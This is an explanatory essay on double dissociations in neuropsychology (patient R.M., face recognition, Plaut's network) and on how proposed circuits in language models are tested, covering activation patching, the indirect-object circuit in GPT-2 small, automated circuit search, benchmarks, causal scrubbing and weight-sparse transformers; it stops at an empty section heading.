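In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber recommended looking for a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A but not B and another has lost B but not A. To see why this helps, suppose four people with brain injuries take a face recognition test and an object recognition test. Their scores here are invented.

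| Patient | Faces | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 90% |
| Ben | 90% | 50% |
| Carla | 90% | 60% |
| Dev | 10% | 30% |

Anna's scores alone could mean that a single system recognizes both faces and objects, and that faces are harder. But then Ben, who has trouble with objects, should have even more trouble with faces. If objects were harder instead, that would explain Ben's scores but not Anna's. Two systems would explain both patients' scores, if Anna's injury damaged one system and Ben's damaged the other.

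Carla and Dev also seem to have opposite problems, because Carla recognizes faces better than objects and Dev recognizes objects better than faces. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice showed that damage to a single system can produce this pattern. Face recognition might survive mild damage and then collapse, while object recognition declines steadily. Carla would then have mild damage to the system and Dev severe damage, which would explain why Dev does worse than Carla on both tests.

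Shallice's remedy was to compare the patients with each other on each task. Ben does better than Anna with faces, and Anna does better than Ben with objects. Let r stand for how much of a single system still works, and assume that having more of it never makes anyone worse at either task. Ben's higher score for faces then requires

r(Ben) > r(Anna),

while Anna's higher score for objects requires

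r(Anna) > r(Ben).

Both can't be true, so different amounts of damage to one such system cannot explain Anna's and Ben's scores. This crossover matters more than whether each patient's better score is normal. Davies points out that two patients can each have one normal score and one impaired score without differing significantly from each other on both tasks.

Cases of real patients have overturned theories in much this way. In the 1960s, the leading theory of memory held that new information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The theory could explain H.M., who could repeat six digits in order but could not store new events in long-term memory after an operation removed parts of both temporal lobes. When Elizabeth Warrington told Shallice about K.F., who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally, Shallice replied that this was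 theoretically impossible.

K.F.'s case undermined the theory even without H.M.'s, because the theory implied that anyone with such poor short-term memory would also have poor long-term memory. A single dissociation can therefore be strong evidence against a theory that rules it out, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

### R.M. and the cheaters

R.M. was 25 when he had a bicycle accident in 1974. In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange*, Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) describe damage on both sides of his brain to the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, and the front of the temporal lobes. The temporal damage also disconnected both amygdalae, small structures involved in emotion, from their main source of input. R.M. had severe amnesia, but his IQ scores were ordinary, and he volunteered at a hospital five days a week. His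 family said he did not realize when someone was taking advantage of him.

Stone and colleagues gave R.M. 65 versions of the selection task. In 18 of them the rule was a social contract, such as that campers who go canoeing must have a clean bunkhouse. Another 23 had precautionary rules, such as that people who work with toxic chemicals must wear a safety mask. The remaining 24 were mostly descriptive. The researchers had tried each problem on 37 people without brain damage, and used only the social contract and precautionary problems that at least 65% of those people had solved. They also tested R.B. and B.G., two patients whose injuries overlapped with R.M.'s.

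| | Precautions | Social contracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70.0% | 38.9% | 31.1 points |
| R.B. | 85.0% | 83.0% | 2.0 points |
| B.G. | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| People without brain damage (average) | 71.0% | 69.8% | 1.2 points |

R.M. did about as well as healthy people on precaution problems but much worse on social contract problems. He solved seven of the 18 social contract problems, five or six fewer than he would have solved at his success rate on precautions. That is a small number of problems in one man, but the deficit is large compared with the variation among healthy people, whose differences between the two kinds of problem had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points.

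Since this is a single dissociation, Stone and colleagues had to show that the social contracts were not simply harder, and they offered three arguments. First, healthy people did equally well on both kinds of problem, and their scores were low enough that a difference in difficulty would have shown up. The two kinds were also nearly identical in average length, at about 154 words. Second, R.B. had lost more brain tissue than R.M. but did almost equally well on both kinds, so extensive damage does not automatically make social contracts harder. Third, the problems R.M. got wrong were not the ones healthy people found hard. The correlations between his results and theirs were close to zero for both kinds of problem.

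These arguments make difficulty an unlikely explanation, at least in the ordinary sense of a problem that more people get wrong. They do not show that R.M. had lost a cheater detector. Two equally hard tasks can depend on different abilities, and R.M. had trouble understanding other people's thoughts and feelings. On a test of recognizing words for mental states, such as "know" and "imagine", his answers matched the usual ones 82% of the time, compared with 97% for R.B. and 96% for B.G. He was also worse than both at noticing when a character in a story had accidentally said something awkward or insulting.

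To understand a social contract, a person has to work out what each side wants, but they can recognize that a worker without a mask is in danger without knowing what anyone wants. If R.M. had lost some of his ability to understand desires and intentions, he could have failed at social contracts without losing any mechanism dedicated to detecting cheating. The results from R.B. and B.G. don't rule this out, because both did well on the tests of mental states and on the social contracts.

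The Center for Evolutionary Psychology, where Cosmides and Tooby worked, went further than the paper in its public summary, calling the dissociation extremely difficult to explain without a specialized ability to detect cheaters. The case is strong evidence against theories in which the same procedure handles social contracts and precautions and the two don't otherwise differ. But it doesn't show whether the damage affected a cheater detector or a wider ability to understand people.

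Stone and colleagues acknowledged that the finding would be much stronger with a patient who showed the opposite pattern. They suggested looking for one among people with damage to the medial frontal cortex or the anterior cingulate, areas that are active when people anticipate pain. Someone who no longer felt anxious about a coming danger might reason badly about precautions but well about social contracts.

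A 1987 study by Maljkovic found that people with schizophrenia had trouble with logical reasoning but could detect cheaters normally. This suggests that reasoning about social contracts does not depend on whatever had impaired their logical reasoning. The finding doesn't complete the double dissociation, which would also need someone who has trouble reasoning about precautions.

### Two kinds of rule in the scanner

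Functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, lets researchers compare the two kinds of rule in healthy people. Fiddick, Spampinato and Grafman (2005), in *Social contracts and precautions activate different neurological systems*, scanned 12 men and 12 women. Social contracts produced more activity in several frontal areas and in the left angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, while precautions produced more in other areas, including the insula on both sides.

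In *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, Ermer, Guerin and colleagues (2006) had people in a scanner read a story containing a rule and then, as a separate step, look at cards one at a time and answer whether each person could have broken it. The 12 people in the final analysis were correct about 91% of the time with social contracts and 92% with precautions. Their average response time was also the same for both, just under 1.9 seconds, so the difference in brain activity is unlikely to be because one kind of problem was harder.

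While people read the stories, social contracts produced more activity than precautions in parts of the temporal lobes and in the posterior cingulate. Ermer and colleagues associate these areas with understanding mental states, and R.M.'s damage included the front of the temporal lobe. In the temporal areas, the activity for individual social contracts overlapped little with the activity for individual precautions, so the difference did not come from one or two unusual stories.

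For the cards, however, no area was significantly more active for social contracts than for precautions, even though this was the stage at which people picked out possible cheaters. Several areas were more active for precautions. Ermer and colleagues reply that people need to work out what everyone wants when they first interpret a bargain, and need not do it again for each card. This is plausible, and the short card displays also gave weaker signals than the long stories. Still, the most direct comparison of cheater detection with danger detection found no extra activity for cheater detection.

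That pattern only partly supports Sperber and Girotto, who think that people's answers depend mostly on how they understand the story and that choosing cards is just categorization. If choosing cards were the same simple operation for every rule, brain activity at that stage should not have differed between rules, but precautions and descriptive rules both produced more activity than social contracts in some areas.

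The results of the two studies also partly conflict. Fiddick and colleagues found more activity for social contracts in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the top of the frontal lobes. Ermer and colleagues found more activity for precautions in a nearby region while people read the stories. The designs differed, and both samples were small. In their stories, Ermer and colleagues also told participants that someone might have cheated or might be in danger, so some of the activity could reflect thoughts about dishonesty or danger in general.

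Brain damage and stimulation are better tests than differences in activity of whether an area is necessary for reasoning about one kind of rule, because they interfere with the area itself. Even a perfectly repeatable difference in activity would not show that the area is necessary. People might get annoyed when they read about cheats, for example, and the areas involved in annoyance would become active without helping them choose a card.

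### Faces

Face recognition is a better-supported case. Some patients with prosopagnosia, the loss of the ability to recognize faces after brain damage, have little trouble with other objects. This alone might mean only that faces are harder to recognize because they are so alike. But Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997), in *What is special about face recognition?*, describe a man with the opposite problem. After a head injury, C.K. could not recognize many objects by sight and had severe difficulty reading, but he recognized faces normally. They tested him in nineteen experiments, using caricatures, disguised faces, faces altered to look older and many other kinds of pictures. If faces were just harder objects to recognize, C.K. should not have been able to recognize them so well.

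Prosopagnosia is often less selective than it first appears. *Can Face Recognition Really be Dissociated from Object Recognition?* reports that some people with prosopagnosia made errors only with faces but were also slow with other objects. When the researchers showed pictures very briefly, the same people could have trouble with both. An ability may therefore seem spared only because the test was too easy. This weakens the claim that prosopagnosia affects faces alone, but C.K.'s case still makes it difficult to explain the whole pattern by saying that faces are harder to recognize than objects. People with prosopagnosia can have some trouble with objects and still show a crossover with C.K., as long as they do better than he does with objects and worse with faces.

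Brain scans have also located an area in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe, that responds more strongly to faces than to other things. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues named it the fusiform face area. One of Fodor's nine marks of a module is having its own brain circuitry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists face recognition in the fusiform gyrus as a candidate for this.

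Doctors placed electrodes on the brain of a 45-year-old man to find the source of his seizures. Two of them, a centimetre apart, lay over face-selective parts of the right fusiform gyrus. When researchers passed a brief current between these two, the face of the person in front of him looked distorted, as if its features had drooped. He saw no such distortion when they only pretended to turn on the current, or when they stimulated a pair of nearby electrodes. A television and some words on a balloon looked slightly different under stimulation, but not dramatically distorted as faces did.

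This is much more direct evidence of involvement than a scan, but it is limited evidence of specificity, because the researchers tested the television and the balloon only once each and the man knew they were asking about changes in what he saw. The current did not noticeably impair his ability to name famous faces. He correctly named four out of five photographs with it on and three out of five with it off.

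Later researchers stimulated 52 sites in the fusiform area across several patients, including 24 face-selective sites. According to *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, patients reported distorted faces only when real current reached some of the face-selective sites. A person may therefore not need every area that responds strongly to faces in order to see them properly, at least as far as such brief stimulation can reveal.

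Psychologists also disagree about what the area does. It might serve visual expertise of any kind, and respond to faces because most people have spent their whole lives learning to tell them apart. To test this, Isabel Gauthier and Michael Tarr trained people to recognize Greebles, a family of artificial objects. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* recounts that the area responded to Greebles in people who had become experts on them, to birds in bird experts, and to cars in car experts. Other experiments suggested that the area was responding to features of these objects that resemble faces. More detailed scans then gave new support to the expertise view, but also raised the possibility that the area contains several smaller parts that respond to different things.

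C.K.'s case does not settle this question, because he was as much an expert on faces as anyone. A more useful patient would be a birdwatcher who could no longer recognize faces but could still tell similar birds apart at a glance. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* explains that people who think the area is specific to faces also tend to regard it as part of our genetic inheritance, while defenders of the expertise view give experience a central role. The evidence that some part of the brain matters especially to face recognition is therefore stronger than the evidence about what that part does or why it exists.

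### Double dissociations without separate modules

Two patients with opposite impairments, a pattern called a double dissociation, are better evidence for separate modules than one patient, but they don't guarantee that the system has a module for each ability. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced this pattern in an artificial neural network that had no such modules.

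The network learned to produce a written word's meaning, represented as a set of features. It had two sets of connections. The feedforward connections led from the letters towards the meaning and produced a first approximation. The recurrent connections ran from the meaning to a group of "clean-up" units and back, and gradually corrected the approximation. Both sets took part in reading every word.

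Plaut gave concrete words, such as "chair", more features than abstract words, such as "truth". Because the features of concrete words also tended to occur together, the network learned to use its recurrent connections more effectively for these words. The connections could often correct even a poor first approximation to a concrete word's meaning. Abstract words benefited less from this correction, so they depended more on an accurate first approximation.

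Plaut then damaged the network in two ways. Removing 20% of the feedforward connections severely impaired its reading of abstract words but had less effect on concrete words. Removing 70% of the recurrent connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* notes that, by the standard reasoning, these results would be evidence of separate modules for concrete and abstract words. The network did have two distinguishable parts, but one produced an initial estimate of a word's meaning and the other corrected it.

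Shallice had already described how two tasks may share all their modules but make different demands on them. Partial damage to one module then harms one task more, and partial damage to the other module harms the other task more. His rule about crossover excludes explanations based on different amounts of damage to a single resource, but not every arrangement in which tasks share parts.

Shallice also gave an example of a double dissociation without separate modules. Suppose that one patient has a blind spot 9 degrees from the centre of vision and another has one at 15 degrees. Each can see where the other cannot, so they form a perfect double dissociation. But the injuries affected different places in a continuous map, not separate modules for seeing at 9 and 15 degrees.

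Chance can produce similar patterns. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) got apparent double dissociations from a network with a single route and a single mechanism. They argue that these were just the extremes of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher makes a thousand copies of a network and damages each one at random. Most might do about equally badly on two tasks, but a few would happen to do much worse on one, and a few much worse on the other. A researcher who published only those few would seem to have found a double dissociation. Neuropsychology faces this risk because unusual patients are more likely to attract attention than typical ones. The risk is smaller with R.M., because Stone and colleagues had reason to expect social difficulties before they gave him the selection task.

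Dunn and Kirsner raised a more general objection in 1988 and again in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). Shallice's argument about crossover assumes that losing part of a system never improves performance. If such a loss can improve performance, even a perfect crossover may come from a single part.

A camera whose shutter is stuck at a slow speed takes good photographs at night but blurs anyone who is running. If the shutter is stuck at a fast speed instead, the camera takes sharp photographs of runners but leaves night scenes too dark. Two such cameras show a double dissociation between night and action photography, although only the shutter is at fault in each. Christopher Kello and colleagues produced a double dissociation in a neural network in a similar way, by setting one parameter too low or too high.

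Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test called reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij, in a commentary, agree that it is sufficient for inferring at least two processes. The test requires at least three cases. Suppose a third camera has a badly scratched lens and is worse than the fast camera both at night and with runners. Between the slow and fast cameras, better night photographs go with worse action photographs, but between the fast and scratched cameras, both kinds get worse together. If slowing the shutter always helps at night and always hurts with runners, shutter speed alone cannot explain all three cameras, so something else must vary too.

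That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't show what the two things are for. A camera's shutter and lens are separate parts, but they are not modules for night and action photography. Reversed association gives a minimum number of processes, but someone who claims to have found a module for faces or for detecting cheaters is also saying which problem one of those processes handles.

*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes how researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system, a kind of machine people already understand. They concluded that double dissociations in a modular system typically will not reveal its modules.

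Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did something similar with a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers and games consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked which games still worked. Some removals made no difference, some stopped every game, and some stopped only one of the three.

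If damaging a transistor stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games, a researcher who knew nothing about computers might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording point out that this would be badly misleading. A transistor is a tiny switch that takes part in simple operations, such as adding numbers, which are not specific to any game. Donkey Kong may happen to depend on an operation that the other two games don't use. The damage shows that only Donkey Kong, of these three games, needs the transistor, but an untested game might need it too, and engineers did not put it there for Donkey Kong. Anyone who tests the parts of a language model on a few tasks could make the same mistake.

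### Evidence without proof

Few neuropsychologists would be surprised that double dissociations can mislead. Teuber wrote in 1955 that one was needed for "conclusive proof" that a function was specific to a part of the brain, but by 1968 Lawrence Weiskrantz was warning that the inference was not logically sufficient. Davies argues that neuropsychologists use double dissociations as other scientists use evidence, comparing the available explanations and choosing the best one, knowing that a better one may turn up. A network such as Plaut's provides another explanation, which researchers then have to check against what else they know about the patients.

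After brain damage, some patients can read aloud made-up words, such as "slint", but pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". Others can read familiar words but not made-up ones. One theory explains both patterns with two routes from print to speech, one that looks up whole words and one that converts letters to sounds by rule. Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland challenged the need for two routes by training a single network on 2,897 words. It pronounced more than 97% of them correctly, including irregular ones. It was worse than people at reading made-up words, but a later network read them about as well as people do.

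However, researchers in this tradition also relied on a second route, through the meanings of words, to explain the patients' reading. Their routes overlap more than those of the older theory, because the direct route can also read irregular words. The double dissociation did not prove the older theory, but every serious competitor had to explain it, and the competing explanations grew more alike.

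Teuber's original definition required the two patients to have damage in different places. Later neuropsychologists dropped this condition because they were studying the mind rather than the brain, but Davies thinks the location of damage can still strengthen the case for one theory over another. In face recognition, for example, the scans and the electrical stimulation point to the same area, which makes it less likely that the patients are just at the extremes of a bell curve.

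Nick Chater, one of the critics, concludes that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable guide to the structure of the mind, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence. Davies would hardly disagree. The remaining dispute is about how much a double dissociation should count before researchers consider the other evidence. That depends on how many other explanations people have seriously tried to construct.

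On this approach, R.M.'s case is a good reason to prefer theories that treat social contracts and precautions differently. To decide whether he lost a cheater detector or a broader understanding of people, researchers would need another patient who understands what others want and intend and handles precautions normally, but fails to notice when someone has cheated.

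## What tests must a proposed circuit in a language model pass?

Researchers can test a proposed circuit in a language model much more strictly than a proposed cheater detector in the human mind. They can remove any part of the model, measure the effect, put the part back and try another, whereas neuropsychologists have to wait for patients with the right injuries. Researchers can also copy activity from one run of the model into another, which nobody can do with people.

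Several of these tests come from the 2022 work on GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences about Mary and John. Researchers have tried new methods on the same task ever since.

### How Wang and colleagues found their circuit

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. One sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The missing name, Mary, is the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called "indirect object identification".

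A logit is the model's score for a possible next token, and the model converts logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. A difference of d makes the right name e^d times as probable as the wrong one, so GPT-2 small's average difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

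To find out which heads matter, researchers use activation patching, which takes three runs of the model:

1. The clean run. The model processes the original sentence, and the researchers record the output of every head.
2. The corrupted run. The model processes a similar sentence without the crucial information. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to".
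3. The patched run. The model processes the original sentence again, but the researchers overwrite one head's output with its output from the corrupted run.

If the logit difference falls sharply in the patched run, that head was carrying information needed for the answer. But the head might affect the answer directly or only through later heads. Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities with path patching, a variant that sends the replaced output only along the direct routes from one head to a chosen destination.

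They first found a few heads in the last layers with large direct effects on the model's final output. Then they worked backwards through the model, looking for the heads that influenced those heads. They sorted the 26 heads they found into seven classes.

| Class | Number of heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Find the earlier occurrence of a repeated word |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at each word, which word came before it |
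| Induction heads | 4 | Find the same repetition with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they take information from |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

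In the example, the duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and take information from the first. The induction heads take information from "went", the word after the first "John", where a previous token head has recorded that "John" came before it. Both groups add the position of the first "John" to the residual stream. At the last word, "to", the S-inhibition heads read this position and make the name movers take less information from "John". The name movers then take most of their information from "Mary" and raise its score.

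Wang and colleagues ran other experiments because patching alone could not have justified assigning these roles to the heads. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would output if it took information from a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads could signal which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with their output on altered sentences, and found that position matters more than the name. The logit difference was normally 3.55 in these experiments. It fell to 2.45 when the position was right but the name was random, and to −0.99 when the name was right but the position pointed to "Mary", which means the model now preferred "John".

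If the model rules out whichever name appears twice, as the account claims, repeating "Mary" should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the usual sentences. Inserting an extra mention of "John" instead did no harm, so the added sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

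The model needs more than the 26 heads to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout, and when they removed every MLP block after the first, the model could no longer do the task. They did not work out what those blocks contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when the heads in C work normally and every other head's output is replaced by an average. F(M) is the average logit difference for M.

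A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model, so that

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, which means that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and gets the right answer if either one works. A circuit that includes only one of them will be perfectly faithful. Removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because the circuit then fails while the model still gets the right answer.

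Completeness generalizes this check. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. The gaps were small when they removed heads at random or removed a whole class at once. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

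Minimality means that the circuit contains no passengers. For every head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The set K is there because some heads matter only when others are missing, as the backup heads do. Every head passed, but the standard was low. Some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value, even with K chosen to make them look important.

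A circuit can be faithful to the model and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few others. Its gap was only 0.1, so it matched the model more closely than the full circuit did, but it behaved much less like the model once they removed heads. Including the extra heads made the circuit more complete but worsened its faithfulness score, partly because the negative name movers make the right answer less likely.

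### Patching in both directions

Replacing clean activity with corrupted activity tests necessity by showing whether the behaviour weakens when a part loses its information. Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, running the model on the corrupted sentence but giving one part its activity from the clean sentence. If the right answer returns, that part's information was sufficient to restore it.

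Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, an online guide, gives a formula for the amount restored:

(patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted),

where each word stands for the logit difference in that run. For example, if the difference is 3.5 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 1.4 after patching, the part has restored 40% of the behaviour. The guide treats a high score as evidence of necessity, but this is a mistake under the usual definitions. The two directions can give opposite results for the same part.

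A researcher who patches in only one direction may overlook heads that contribute to a behaviour. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one has no effect, but restoring one when both are missing brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both heads, removing either one stops it, but restoring only one when both are missing has no effect.

Restoring a single part is also a weaker test than running a circuit alone, because the rest of the model still works normally on the corrupted sentence. For a whole circuit, faithfulness tests sufficiency, and removing the circuit from the model tests necessity.

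### Automated searches and their scores

Finding the 26 heads by hand took a long series of experiments. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated much of this work with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts at the output and works backwards through the graph of components. At each component, it takes the incoming connections one by one, replaces what they carry with corrupted activity, and measures how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a threshold chosen by the researcher, ACDC deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit.

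The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits, including the one for identifying indirect objects. Conmy and colleagues reported only that it recovered most of a circuit, measured against what people had already found, a comparison that is valid only if those earlier findings were correct.

ACDC is slow because it needs a separate run for every connection. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's score would change with a tiny change in each part's activity. The estimated effect of patching a part is

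(corrupted activity − clean activity) × gradient.

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate these numbers for every part. The estimate extrapolates from the gradient at a single point, so it goes wrong where the gradient changes. Newer versions average the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted activity. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, now includes thirteen search algorithms.

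The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares these methods by testing circuits from each at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. It rescales faithfulness so that 1 means the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every part corrupted. A method's score is the average distance of its circuits' faithfulness from 1 across all sizes, so lower scores are better.

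*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on test questions the competitors could not see. The table gives the lowest distance any method achieved.

| Task and model | Random circuits | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Addition and subtraction, Llama 3.1 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
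| Harder school science questions, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

Search methods clearly find parts that matter, though they do less well on harder tasks. A method that works on one model can also fail on another. For example, one method scored 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5.

A method can get a near-perfect score of 0.02 even if it gets the smallest circuits wrong, because the benchmark averages over the whole range of circuit sizes. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections take up only a hundredth of that range, so getting all of them wrong could worsen the score by only about 0.01. The score mostly reflects medium and large circuits, which people would find hardest to understand.

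Methods have continued to improve. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a gradient-based method that beat the benchmark's original methods on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and came second on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method with another newer one on twelve combinations of model and task, using the public test questions. Its method had an average distance of about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for the other. The other method's circuits often favored the right answer more strongly than the full model did. Such circuits score well on another of the benchmark's measures, which rewards performance, but they describe the model poorly.

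All these scores come from running circuits alone, so they measure sufficiency. They do not show whether a method has found the correct circuit, which would require a known correct circuit for comparison. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

### Six circuits under statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, examined six circuits that other researchers had been using as reference answers. Two came from transformers that a compiler had built from short programs, so the correct circuits were known in advance. The other four came from trained models. Two of these are in GPT-2 small. One is the indirect-object circuit, and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.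 The remaining two are in much smaller models, where one continues a repeated sequence and the other predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

Shi and colleagues turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- Equivalence. On a random example, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
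- Independence. After researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the performance of the intact model.
- Minimality. Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To get useless connections for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and then removed parts of them.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
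|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated sequences | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled programs show that a circuit can pass the tests. Failing the equivalence test is less serious than it sounds, because the test counts how often the model beats the circuit but ignores by how much. A circuit that is very slightly worse on every sentence therefore fails as badly as a useless one. Passing the equivalence and independence tests is also limited evidence, because it means only that the researchers detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

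The minimality results are easier to interpret. They show that many connections in the published circuits were unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for predicting later years, with little effect on faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also ran less strict tests, in which a circuit only has to do better than random ones. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing equally large random sets of connections from the rest of the model. The same was true of the other three circuits from trained models, so all four are far from arbitrary.

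For the two circuits in GPT-2 small, replacing the activity of the circuit alone did more harm than replacing the activity of the entire model. This odd result disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros as the replacement, so a necessity score depends partly on the method of removal.

### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests the list of parts in a circuit, but not the description of what they do. Someone could swap the labels "duplicate token head" and "name mover head" without changing any of the scores. *Causal Scrubbing* proposes a test that covers the description too. It came from Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where Wang and colleagues did their work.

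The idea is that a description of a circuit implies which activity researchers can exchange without harming the model's performance. Suppose that somebody says a neuron registers only whether a piece of text in a program opened with a single or a double quotation mark. Then two kinds of exchange should be harmless:

1. The neuron's activity on one text with a double quotation mark should be interchangeable with its activity on any other text with a double quotation mark.
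2. The activity of any part that supposedly does not matter should be interchangeable with that part's activity on any text at all.

If performance falls after these exchanges, the description is incomplete. This test is harder to pass than one that uses averages, because real activity varies from text to text and can disturb the circuit in many more ways than a single fixed value can.

A researcher can always pass causal scrubbing by claiming that every part of the model matters and that no two values are equivalent, because the test then has no values to exchange. The test is therefore informative only for descriptions simpler than the model.

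### Circuits in sparse models

The strongest results so far come from models built to be easy to understand. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights were zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, so researchers have fewer paths to trace.

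The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, and had an algorithm search for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were made up of single neurons and channels, which are far smaller than attention heads. To pass, a circuit had to give the right answer a typical probability of about 86% while every neuron and channel outside it was held at its average over the training text. At the same level of performance, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models.

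One circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, chooses the quotation mark that closes a piece of text. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the point where the model has to close the text.

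Gao and colleagues found that their circuits could do the tasks with everything else in the models fixed at its average, and that removing only the circuits severely damaged the models' performance. These are the same two tests used on the indirect-object circuit, but the parts of these circuits are much smaller, and no large blocks are left running unexplained.

They also used one circuit, which closes lists in Python, to predict mistakes. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The circuit estimates how deeply nested the text is by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over everything so far. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model omit the second bracket. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is more impressive than the trick with a repeated "Mary", because few people would expect a long list to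 have this effect.

Even these circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. For some tasks, Gao and colleagues could replace the exact activity of each part with one of two values, but for others this harmed performance. They also found that replacing supposedly irrelevant activity with random activity from the training text harmed performance much more than replacing it with an average.

Gao and colleagues argue that replacing a part's activity with its average is still a reasonable test. The average may be abnormal for that part, but abnormal values should harm a circuit much more often than they help it. Gao and colleagues also think this test reveals more of a circuit than ordinary activation patching. One of their tasks depends on whether a variable contains a set or a piece of text. The clean and corrupted programs use the same variable name, so a head that copies the name has the same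 activity in both. Patching that head changes nothing, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the head does not matter.

Sparse models have clearer circuits, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models.

### Unstated assumptions

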